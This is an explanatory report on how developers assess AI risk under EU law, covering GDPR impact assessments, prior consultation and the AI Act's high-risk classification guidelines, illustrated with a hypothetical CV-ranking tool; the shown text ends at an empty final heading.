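# Official guidance and conformity assessment for developers' AI risk assessments

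## Risk assessment duties, compliance uncertainty and conformity assessment

A risk assessment duty requires a company to work out what harm its product could do, record the result and act on it. Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place this duty on the developer ("provider" in EU law), meaning whoever builds an AI system or model and puts it on the market. When a developer judges its own risk or compliance, this is called a self-assessment. These laws usually list the factors to consider but don't specify how much each one counts or when the work is good enough.

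Officials have four main ways to fill that gap. They can publish guidance, which explains how they read the law and is normally not binding. They can give an advance ruling, which answers a question about one named system before the developer acts. They can review the developer's assessment themselves. Or they can leave the checking to an approved testing or auditing body through conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets set requirements.

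### Why developers assess their own risks

The main reason is that developers know more about their systems than officials do. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, add that AI is a collection of technologies with very different uses, and that both the models and the uses change quickly. A fixed rule about design can therefore fail to achieve its purpose. Their example is a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, which often correlate with race, and the ban may even stop the developer from detecting this.

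Coglianese and Crum propose management-based regulation instead. A firm has to identify its risks, write procedures to address them, monitor the results and keep the plan up to date. Inspectors or outside auditors may examine the plan. Coglianese and Crum cite research from other fields that found less toxic air pollution in US states with mandatory prevention planning, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to plan for hazards. Many harms from AI are harder to define or trace than emissions and illnesses, which officials can measure and count, so the same success is far from assured. Coglianese and Crum accept that a fixed test still suits a narrow function such as AI-assisted brakes in a car, and they leave open who should carry the planning duty and how demanding it should be.

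For example, a small developer might sell employers a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The employer uploads a job advertisement and the applications, the software scores each CV, and the recruiter sees the applicants listed from highest score to lowest. The developer trained the scoring on its customers' past hiring decisions. The tool rejects nobody by itself, but an applicant ranked 300th out of 400 will probably not get an interview, because few recruiters read that far down.

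Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after it turned out to favour men, a bias that Coglianese and Crum trace to training data in which male applicants far outnumbered women. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025, *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*). Under an amendment to the Act, the duties for most of the uses on its high-risk list start on 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

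### Risk factors and thresholds

A risk factor is a feature of a system or its use that the assessor has to weigh under the law or the guidance, such as scale, autonomy or the people affected. For the CV-ranking tool, the factors might include the number of applicants, how far down the list recruiters read, and whether an unsuccessful applicant can learn the reason and object. Each factor is sensible, but they are hard to combine. Suppose one employer uses the tool on 200 applicants a year and automatically rejects the bottom half, while another uses it on 200,000 and has a person read every CV. An assessor cannot tell from a list of factors alone which use is riskier, or whether either is risky enough to trigger the duty.

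With a threshold, a developer can tell whether the duty applies by measuring instead of weighing factors. If the duty covered every tool that ranks more than 10,000 applicants a year, the developer could count the applicants. But a tool that ranked 9,999 would not be covered, even if it automatically rejected most of them.

The AI Act combines the two methods for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different purposes. By default, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, and so as posing "systemic risk", once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the consultancy EY (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the kinds of input and output, according to the text reproduced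 in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue against the classification, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

Legal theorists discuss the same choice as one between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. (Technical standards, which engineers write, are different and are discussed below.) Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply (Kaplow, 1992, *Rules Versus Standards*). People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it means for them than to follow a standard that gets its content only after they have acted.

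Guidance makes a standard somewhat more like a rule. The authority interprets the standard once, instead of every developer paying a lawyer to do it, and evidence from medical devices suggests that this can also shorten approval. But officials have to decide hard cases early, and their examples become outdated as the technology changes.

### Scope, adequacy and reliance

Compliance uncertainty covers three different doubts. A developer may not know whether a duty applies to its system (scope), whether its assessment is good enough (adequacy), or whether an official acceptance will hold later (reliance).

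The CV-ranking tool raises all of them. Suppose the developer also sells a cheaper version that only copies exam results from CVs into a table the employer can sort. Whether that version "ranks" applicants is a question of scope. Suppose the developer has compared the scores of men and women and found a small gap. Whether it must also test for age, disability and ethnic origin, and how small a gap must be, are questions of adequacy. Finally, suppose an official reviews the tests in March and is satisfied. If the developer installs a newer language model in September, or a court reads the law more strictly, the official's conclusion may no longer hold.

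A measure can remove one doubt and leave the others. A published list of high-risk uses helps with scope but not with how many groups to test. A safe harbour, which protects whoever meets a stated condition from some or all liability, addresses reliance, but only for developers who can tell whether they meet the condition. Each scheme below is therefore assessed on which of the three doubts it reduces, the evidence that it does so, and its cost.

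### How uncertain standards change behaviour

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986), the classic economic analysis of vague duties, found that they can make firms either careful or careless. A small example shows why.

An authority detects and fines every firm that spends less on care than the standard requires. The fine is the same however far the firm falls short. If firms know that the standard is 10, a firm facing a fine of 12 and a firm facing a fine of 20 both spend 10, because that is cheaper than either fine.

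Now let the standard lie anywhere from 5 to 15 with equal chance, and let the firms learn its position only after they have spent their money. The average is still 10. A firm that spends x, where x is between 5 and 15, can expect a total cost in care and fines of

x + F × (15 − x) / 10

If the firm facing F = 20 spends 10, its expected total cost is now 20, because it still has an even chance of being fined. Spending 15 removes that risk, so it spends 15. The firm facing F = 12 would also have to spend 15 to be safe, and spending 10 would bring its expected total to 16. Doing nothing and paying the fine costs only 12, so it spends nothing.

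| What firms know about the standard | Firm facing F = 12 spends | Firm facing F = 20 spends |
|---|---|---|
| It is 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It lies between 9 and 11 | 11 | 11 |
| It lies between 5 and 15 | 0 | 15 |

No fixed fine cures this. While the range runs from 5 to 15, a firm does nothing if the fine is below 15 and spends 15 if the fine is above it; it never spends 10. Narrowing the range works much better, as the middle row shows, and narrowing the range is what guidance on adequacy is for. (The leap between extremes is partly a product of the even spread. If the standard were more likely to lie near 10 than near the ends, a firm that complied at all would usually stop short of 15.)

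The same arithmetic applies to the other two doubts. For scope, if the standard is fixed at 10 but the firms see only a 60 per cent chance that the duty applies to them, doing nothing costs the firm facing F = 20 an expected 12, so it spends 10. The firm facing F = 12 has an expected cost of only 7.2, so it ignores the duty.

Firms have less reason to rely on an official's answer when the authority might later reverse it. In the earlier example with a range of 5 to 15, an official might tell both firms that 10 is enough, with a 30 per cent chance that the authority will later demand 15 and fine any firm that spent less. Spending 10 would have an expected cost of 16 for one firm and 13.6 for the other, so the first would spend 15 and the second nothing, as they would have done without the official's answer. With these numbers, both firms act on the answer only if the chance of a reversal is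 below one in six.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, give the general form of the argument. Their firm chooses the level x of a harmful activity, so more care means a lower x. Write H(x) for the harm and P(x) for the chance that x breaches the standard, and let a firm in breach pay for all the harm. At the socially best level x*, the firm's gain from slightly more of the activity is

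[1 − P(x*)] · H′(x*) − P′(x*) · H(x*)

where the prime marks a rate of increase. The left-hand term reflects the chance of getting away with it, which encourages too little care. The right-hand term reflects the fact that a little more care lowers the chance of having to pay anything at all, which encourages too much. If the total is positive the firm undercomplies, and if it is negative the firm overcomplies. This can happen even when the errors are unbiased and centre on the best level.

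If a firm in breach pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allows, falling just short of the standard costs it almost nothing. The right-hand term then disappears, and uncertainty leads only to too little care. If the firm pays for all the harm, risk aversion pushes it towards too much care.

*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) provides some experimental support. It varied the spread of a legal standard in a laboratory and found that slight vagueness led to overcompliance and greater vagueness to undercompliance. The firm facing F = 12 in the table follows the same pattern. The experiment was abstract, however. According to Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, participants moved a slider and saw the payoff for each position. A developer facing a new AI law isn't shown the payoffs and can only guess at the odds.

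Uncertainty also raises the firms' own costs. In the example, they pay 15 and 12 where a clear standard would have cost them 10, and both would be better off even with a clear standard of 11. Baker and Raskolnikov show that vague law hurts firms whenever authorities pursue the worst violations first or scale the penalty to the violation, and they use this to explain why large companies accept stricter rules as long as the rules are clear. In their model, greater uncertainty about the chance of detection or the size of the sanction does not hurt firms in this way. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law review article, similarly argues that lower uncertainty tends to produce both more compliant positions and greater private gains.

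Vague law affects firms differently when a regulator approves proposals in advance. Baker and Raskolnikov assume a cautious regulator, who is more likely to approve a proposal the more comfortably it clears the legal standard. Under this assumption, firms gain from vague law because the regulator will sometimes conclude that the law requires very little. The same assumption is worrying for advance rulings, because a cautious authority will say yes mainly in easy cases, where the developer had the least need to ask.

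*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) argues that some uncertainty can be useful because care costs some people more than others. A clear common standard leads a wide range of people to take exactly the same amount of care. With some noise in enforcement, the consequences no longer change abruptly at the standard, so people with low costs do more and those with high costs do less, which is roughly what society would want. People also guess at what is "reasonable" partly from their own situation, which has a similar effect. The argument has some force for AI, where a two-person company and a very large one may have to follow the same text. It supports leaving some room for judgement, but it doesn't justify the range of 5 to 15, because Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci accept that high uncertainty can weaken the incentive to comply.

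### The parts of conformity assessment

Most of the vocabulary of conformity assessment comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a document of the two main international standards organisations. An assessment starts from a requirement, which can be general or detailed. "The tool must not discriminate unfairly" is general. A technical standard can make it detailed by specifying the groups to compare, the sample size and the largest acceptable gap between groups. Without such a standard, the assessor has to decide these things, and the doubt about what is adequate only moves from the developer to the assessor.

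In the EU, a harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then referenced in the Official Journal. It carries a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows it is legally treated as meeting the requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise.

Assessments also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own product. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control is still a first party. A second party has a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC give purchasers and regulators who protect the public as examples. A third party is independent of the developer and has no such interest. The definition depends on control and interest, so a certifier can be a third party even if the developer pays its fee.

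The assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a statement of conformity, which is called a declaration if it comes from a first party and a certificate if it comes from a third party. An accreditation body, in turn, attests that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

A non-binding guide from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains the EU product law terms for several of these roles. Internal control is conformity assessment by the developer alone, and the AI Act prescribes it for most of its listed high-risk uses. A notified body is a public or private testing or certification organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

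Checks continue after a product is sold. A certifier repeats some of its checks to keep the certificate valid, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on the EU market, can order a correction or a withdrawal even if the product is certified. ISO/IEC state that the assurance given by a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees," so any protection for a developer that relied on a certificate has to come from legislation or a contract.

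### Certifying a product, a management system or a risk assessment

The meaning of a certificate depends on what the certifier examined. A product certificate for the CV-ranking tool would cover a particular version. The certifier would run test applications through it and compare the results with the requirements. This is the most direct evidence about the tool, but it also goes out of date the fastest, because a new language model or new training data may change the rankings.

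A management system certificate covers how the developer works, including who approves a release, how staff test for bias and what happens after a complaint. It can remain valid through many versions of the tool. But a developer can follow good procedures and still sell a tool that ranks women too low, and the certifier may never have run the tool.

Certifying a risk assessment means examining the developer's document and the claims in it. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The claim "We tested 5,000 CVs and found a gap of two points between men and women" can be verified. "The remaining risk to applicants is low" is mostly a prediction about employers the developer has not yet met, so an assessor can at most validate it. An assessor may verify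 every test result in the file and still have no firm basis for the claim about remaining risk, which is usually the one that matters legally.

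## Data protection impact assessments: a published list of risk criteria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a longer record of official guidance on risk factors than any other law that applies to AI. Before the GDPR, companies had to notify regulators of most processing of personal data, and regulators checked the risky kinds in advance. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the GDPR replaced this system with self-assessment in May 2018. A company now judges for itself whether its use of personal data is risky enough to need a written analysis, called a data protection impact assessment.

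The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The employer is normally the controller for the CV-ranking tool. The developer usually processes the applications on the employer's behalf and has to help with the assessment, though it may itself be a controller for the data it chose to train on. According to the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), known as WP248, a supplier can also assess its own product and give customers the assessment to build on. For example, a maker of smart meters might do this for utility companies. Each customer still has to assess its own use of the product.

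### What Article 35 requires

Article 35 requires an assessment before any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. It names three situations that always qualify:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, if decisions with legal or similarly significant effects rest on it
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of criminal records
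- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place.

The CV-ranking tool probably falls under the rule on automated evaluation, since recruiters base their decisions on its scores. But a lawyer could dispute whether the evaluation is "extensive" or its effects "similarly significant", and the list isn't exhaustive anyway.

The assessment has to describe the processing and its purpose, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks. The controller must review the assessment at least when the risk changes. An authority can fine a controller that skips a required assessment or does it incorrectly up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

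### The nine criteria

The Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection regulators, published WP248 to explain what "high risk" means. WP248 lists nine criteria, which apply to the CV-ranking tool roughly as follows.

| Criterion | The CV-ranking tool | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | It scores each applicant, in effect predicting performance at work | Yes |
| Automated decisions with legal or similar effects | A recruiter decides, but rarely reads far down the list | Arguable; yes if the employer rejects the bottom half automatically |
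| Systematic monitoring | Applicants send in their own CVs and nobody observes them | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | A CV may reveal a disability or trade union work | Sometimes |
| Large scale | One employer has 200 applicants a year, another 200,000 | Depends on the employer |
| Matching or combining datasets | The developer trained the scoring on its customers' hiring records | Arguable, and mainly for the developer |
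| Vulnerable people | Applicants, like employees, have much less power than the employer | Probably |
| Innovative technology | A language model reads and scores the CVs | Probably, though less so each year |
| Keeping people from a right, a service or a contract | A low rank can cost an applicant an employment contract | Probably |

The Article 29 Working Party advises that processing which meets two of the criteria will need an assessment in most cases, and that meeting one can be enough. Planned safeguards don't reduce the number of criteria met. If it is unclear whether an assessment is needed, the Working Party recommends doing one.

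This works well for the CV-ranking tool. Even a sceptic who accepts only scoring and the imbalance of power reaches two, so the employer with 200 applicants should expect to need an assessment. Nobody has to settle first what "large scale" means, which is fortunate, because the Working Party gives four things to consider (the number of people, the amount of data, the duration and the geographical area) and no figure for any of them. (Scoring people also matters under the AI Act, where profiling prevents a listed system from escaping the high-risk category.)

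The version that only copies exam results into a table is harder to assess. It meets one criterion because applicants are still in a weak position. It meets a second if a sortable table "evaluates" them, which is the same question of scope as before.

Counting also treats every criterion as equally important, but the Working Party doesn't always follow the count in its own examples. An individual doctor's patient records meet two criteria, sensitive data and vulnerable people, but the Working Party concludes that the doctor probably needs no assessment, citing a recital in the GDPR's preamble. Any controller may decide the same about its own processing if it records its reasons and its data protection officer's view. According to Rijo, Brazil's data protection authority instead looks for one general criterion, such as large scale, together with one specific criterion, such as children's data.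 This adds some structure to the count, but an assessor still has to decide whether each criterion is met.

### National lists and the plan for EU-wide ones

Each national authority must also publish a list of processing that requires an assessment, and may publish a list of processing that doesn't. Entries can be quite specific, such as "online advertising" and "list brokering" on the UK list. These lists are the closest the GDPR comes to a clear rule for companies whose activities appear on them.

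The Working Party meant its nine criteria to help authorities write these lists. But in September 2018 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which had replaced the Working Party, issued 22 opinions on the national drafts. It asked some authorities to add operations and others to remove operations that didn't present a high risk. Regulators using the same criteria had disagreed about which operations were high risk, and companies probably wouldn't be much more consistent. PANELFIT's *In what cases must I carry out a DPIA?*, guidance from an EU research project, describes the more specific national guidance as focused on national concerns. An employer that recruits in several countries therefore has several lists to check. The law firm Fieldfisher compiled the national lists in *National DPIA "blacklists"* (2020).

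In November 2025 the European Commission proposed one EU list of processing that requires an impact assessment and another of processing that is exempt, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The list of exempt processing would become compulsory. The Board would prepare both lists and the Commission would adopt them. According to the legal news site Lexgo, the data protection authorities welcomed common lists but wanted the Board to control them. A June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) gave the Board that control.

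The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament had not yet settled its own, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments for its *Ranking* of members of Parliament by their stance on privacy. The national lists remain in force in the meantime.

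The campaign group EDRi (2026) worries that longer lists of exemptions would weaken preventive safeguards and reduce the role of the authorities. The concern has some merit, because a company that decides its processing is exempt writes no assessment and so never reaches the stage where it might have to consult anyone. The Working Party tried to address this by limiting the exemption to processing that falls strictly within the listed description, but the company itself still judges whether its processing fits.

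### Whether the assessment is good enough

The guidelines help less with judging whether an assessment is adequate. They include a checklist for an acceptable assessment, and controllers may choose their own method as long as it covers the checklist. For each risk, the controller estimates the likelihood and severity, then chooses measures to address it. The only risks listed are security failures, namely unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes to it and its disappearance. The CV-ranking tool could rank women too low even if all the data stayed secure and the software worked as its developer intended. The Article 29 Working Party includes freedom from discrimination among the rights at stake, but the checklist includes nothing on which groups to test or how large a gap between them is tolerable.

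Completing an assessment does not in itself protect an organisation from a fine. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in its assessment and still received a fine under Article 35.

In April 2026 the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced a common template. The EDPB says that, after a consultation that ran until 9 June, all the national authorities are due to adopt it or make their own templates compatible with it. This should save some work for companies that operate across borders. An employer would still have to decide whether a risk is "low" or "high", and that rating matters a great deal because of Article 36.

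### Prior consultation

*Article 36 Prior consultation* (2016) requires a controller to consult the authority if, according to the assessment, the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, this could cover almost every assessment, since a controller writes one only when the risk without safeguards is likely to be high. The Article 29 Working Party, with support from the GDPR's recitals, interprets it as requiring consultation only if the risk remains high after the controller has done what it can to reduce it.

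The guidance gives the example of a company that stores personal data on laptops. If the company encrypts the disks, controls access and keeps secure backups, it may judge the risk reduced enough to go ahead without consulting the data protection authority. The risk remains high if people could suffer serious or irreversible consequences that they may not overcome, such as a layoff or a threat to their lives, or if it seems obvious that the harm will occur. An employer could argue either way about whether an unfair rejection by the CV-ranking tool is that serious.

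The controller has to send the authority the whole assessment. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, and can add six more in a complex case. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing.

The authority's reply settles less than a company might hope. The Working Party notes that the authority needs to give written advice only if it thinks the processing would break the law. After eight weeks of silence, an employer can infer that the authority saw no infringement, but it has no document to show a court or a customer. *The requests for prior consultation* (2020), written by Osiej and Czarnecki for a Polish data protection website, calls the authority's opinion binding and argues that it in effect removes the risk of a later finding against the controller. An authority would find it awkward to fine a company for something it had just examined. But Article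 36 refers only to "advice", and advice about one version of the tool would not cover the next. Consultation can make a company more confident that its assessment is adequate, but the company remains largely unsure whether it can rely on the reply later.

### Why so few controllers ask

Osiej and Czarnecki asked the authorities how many requests they had received in the GDPR's first two and a half years. Finland reported 90, Croatia 35 and Sweden 30. Germany, the EU's largest economy, had one. The Polish authority had given no advice, and had turned away its first request partly because of an incorrect power of attorney. Differences this large are hard to dismiss, although the survey covers only the authorities that replied and is now six years old.

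Osiej and Czarnecki suggest that companies stay away because they fear fines, and report that this is true of managers they deal with in Poland. Finland had imposed fewer fines than Germany (5 compared with 26), which seems to fit this explanation, but it had imposed more per person, based on approximate 2020 populations.

| Country | Requests | Fines | Requests per million people | Fines per million people |
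|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 | 16 | 0.9 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Poland | None that led to advice | 9 | – | 0.2 |

Finland fined more often per inhabitant than Germany did, and Iceland fined more often still. The UK fined least and received few requests. Fear may well keep Polish managers away, but the number of fines does not explain the pattern across countries.

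Some controllers also seem to want help interpreting the law. The Polish authority received a few letters headed "request for prior consultation" that contained questions about how the law applied to a particular situation. Article 36 doesn't give companies a way to get such questions answered, but South Korea's AI law lets a company ask the ministry whether its system is covered.

Employers also have an incentive to find that no high risk remains. Suppose each week of delay costs an employer €10,000. If it rates the remaining risk as high, it must wait up to eight weeks, or 14 in a complex case, at a cost of €80,000 to €140,000, and the authority may still object. If it rates the risk as medium, it can start at once. With a likely fine of €500,000, even the eight-week wait is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 16 per cent. The person choosing between "medium" and "high"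 works for the employer, and the guidelines give few fixed standards for checking that choice.

This is a plausible reason for low use in general, but it can't explain why Finland had 90 requests and Germany had one, because controllers in both countries face the same choice under the same article. National law may account for part of the gap, since member states can require consultation for tasks in the public interest. A low count could also mean that controllers reduced the risks or dropped the worst projects. The number of requests alone cannot separate these explanations, so an authority would have to rescore a random sample of the assessments that controllers did not submit.

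### Filing without waiting for a high risk

Under California's privacy regulations, a business can't avoid filing by rating a risk as medium. It must assess certain kinds of processing, including the use of automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. It doesn't submit the assessments themselves, but by 1 April 2028 it must send the state's privacy agency a summary for 2026 and 2027, with the number of assessments, the categories of personal information involved and an executive's attestation. Later summaries are due each April, and the agency can demand the full reports within 30 days. The agency can learn very little from a summary about whether the assessments are good, so its ability to judge them depends largely on how often it asks for the full reports.

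The EU's AI Act goes further, but for a narrower group. Its Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain "deployers" (organisations that use a high-risk AI system), not from the developer. These are mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, along with users of some systems in finance and insurance. A city council that used the CV-ranking tool to hire staff would have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

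The European Commission published a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The duty to carry out these assessments starts on 2 December 2027. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to use the final template and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A draft notice explains who is covered, when to do the assessment and how it relates to the developer's duties.

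In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an impact assessment that the developer has already carried out, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The council would probably do this for the tool's accuracy and bias, which it has little means of testing itself. The developer would then have a commercial reason to produce a good assessment, even though Article 27 does not bind it. The council would have to add what the developer doesn't know, such as how far down the list its recruiters read. Every covered deployer has to file, however low it rates the risk, but Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve the assessment or reply.

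## The European Commission's guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Developers therefore have much less to weigh than companies do under the GDPR, where they consider nine criteria to decide whether their processing is risky. A system is high-risk if it serves a safety function in certain regulated products or if its purpose appears on a closed list, though a developer can exempt a listed system by showing that it performs only minor tasks. The developer makes the initial classification, which determines whether the system has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as testing, data and human oversight.

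Article 6 also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification with a comprehensive list of examples. The Commission has so far produced a draft of about 150 pages, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Some AI systems are high-risk because of product safety law. A system falls into this group if it is a product covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and that legislation requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

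Much of the doubt on this route is about what "safety component" means. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because the old definition was too unclear for developers to apply, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended Article 6, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI that serves only convenience, performance or other purposes unrelated to safety, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that learns when a lift is busy and sends it to the right floor would presumably be excluded, while software that checks whether the doors are clear would be included. A product also no longer counts if it needs a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

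The other route is the list in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed under each area count, and the Commission can add or remove uses through secondary legislation.

When the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, it has to consider factors such as how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts, how much less power the affected people have than the organisation using it, and whether the harm is reversible. These factors resemble the GDPR criteria, but the Commission weighs them once for a whole category of systems. The developer only has to work out whether its system belongs to that category, so the CV-ranking tool is in the same class whether the employer has 200 applicants or 200,000.

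### How the Commission reads a system's purpose

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its developer intends. To determine that use, the European Commission looks at the instructions, the sales and promotional material, the developer's statements and the technical documentation together. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant whose terms of service forbid use in hiring, while its website shows a recruiter asking for the five best CVs. The prohibition wouldn't keep the assistant out of the high-risk class. Any limit on use has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

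If a developer presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses, even unmentioned ones, as part of the system's purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable.

The Act separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but under the Commission's draft guidelines, a foreseeable use can become an intended one simply because the developer failed to exclude it properly. Developers of general-purpose assistants therefore have good reason to publish detailed lists of forbidden uses and keep their marketing consistent with them. An employer that ignored such a list and used the assistant to rank job applicants could take on the developer's legal duties, because it would have changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one.

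### Human involvement and linked systems

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI system can still be high-risk if a person makes every final decision, because a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight also removed a system from the high-risk class, every system that met this requirement would be exempt from the other rules for high-risk systems.

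An employer that automatically rejects the bottom half of its applicants uses a high-risk system, and so does one whose recruiters read every CV, although the GDPR criteria treat the two differently. A person's role matters only as evidence of what the system does. For instance, it can help show that the system merely prepares material for an assessment that a person makes.

Splitting a tool into parts doesn't change its class either. If the developer of the CV-ranking tool sells it as three modules, one might extract facts from each CV, another compare them with the job advertisement and the third sort the results. The extraction module might be exempt if sold alone, but together the modules rank applicants, so the Commission treats them as a single high-risk system. It does the same for AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little supervision, if their linked actions serve a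 high-risk purpose. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence an individual case.

Without this rule, companies could easily avoid the Act. The rule is harder to apply when the modules come from different companies, since the developer of the extraction module may not know that an employer has connected it to an agent that ranks people. The Commission refers to how the components are configured, which suggests that the company assembling them is responsible. It is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

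### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system needs to meet only one of the article's four conditions. According to the European Commission, the developer doesn't have to assess the size of the risk separately. But the Commission wants developers to interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the phrase about material influence. In practice, a developer has to judge how much its system influences decisions, whichever condition it relies on.

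**Narrow procedural tasks** change the form or location of information without judging it. Software that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for meets the condition, as does software that scans visa files, puts the documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The visa software would fail if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", because that is a value judgement about the evidence. A job description generator meets the condition if a recruiter has already supplied the tasks and qualifications, but not if it chooses the qualifications itself.

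**Improving finished human work.** A tool can meet this condition by flagging contradictions in a completed report or linking the report's conclusions to the evidence, but not by checking a person's decision and proposing a substantially different one. The Commission adds that the improvement should not change the rights or economic position of the people affected. This is hard to apply to tools that find errors, because correcting an error can change both. Suppose an official refuses a benefit and the tool flags a mistake in her calculation of the claimant's income. If she corrects it, the claimant gets the money. The Commission may consider this acceptable because the official makes the change, but its wording doesn't make this clear.

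**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** An employer could use exempt software to search anonymised records of completed hiring decisions for signs of bias. This condition allows more influence than the others do, because the software's findings may lead someone to reconsider a finished decision, provided that person reviews the case properly. The software may not use criteria inferred from past decisions to propose a new assessment. The CV-ranking tool does this, because its developer trained it on past hiring decisions.

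A preparatory task has to come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. Software that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines counts as preparatory, because it supplies general information and doesn't analyse the claim. It wouldn't count if it recommended whether to grant the claim.

### The bar on profiling

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Classifying people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but drawing conclusions about them from those facts is.

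The bar on exemptions for profiling also protects people other than those the decision is about. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system looks for hiring decisions that deviate from company policy. It might have been exempt as a detector of patterns, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters who conduct the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics. The Commission doesn't regard customs software as profiling when it estimates a shipment's risk from its route and contents, because the software evaluates goods and not a person.

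Most software that scores individuals will fail because it profiles them, however little it influences the final decision. Developers would save time by checking for profiling before they consider the four conditions.

### Documenting and registering an exemption

A developer that claims an exemption avoids the requirements for high-risk systems, but it has to document its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, identify the condition that applies and explain why the system doesn't profile people.

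The 2026 amendment kept both duties. The European Parliament and Council removed two items from the registration form but considered registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. National authorities can ask for the assessment. If they disagree with it, they can order the developer to meet the high-risk requirements, and they can fine a developer that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements.

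The database does not cover systems whose developers think they fall outside Annex III altogether, because those developers have nothing to document or register under these rules. The difference between a system outside Annex III and one that is listed but exempt can be slight. The Commission treats software that finds discriminatory wording in job advertisements as outside the list, and software that schedules interviews as listed but exempt. Neither is high-risk, but only the scheduling software has to be registered in the database.

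A developer unsure whether its system falls within the high-risk categories can save itself work by deciding that it doesn't, and an authority searching the database would then not find the system. Exemptions under the GDPR have a similar weakness.

### Applying the test to the CV-ranking tool

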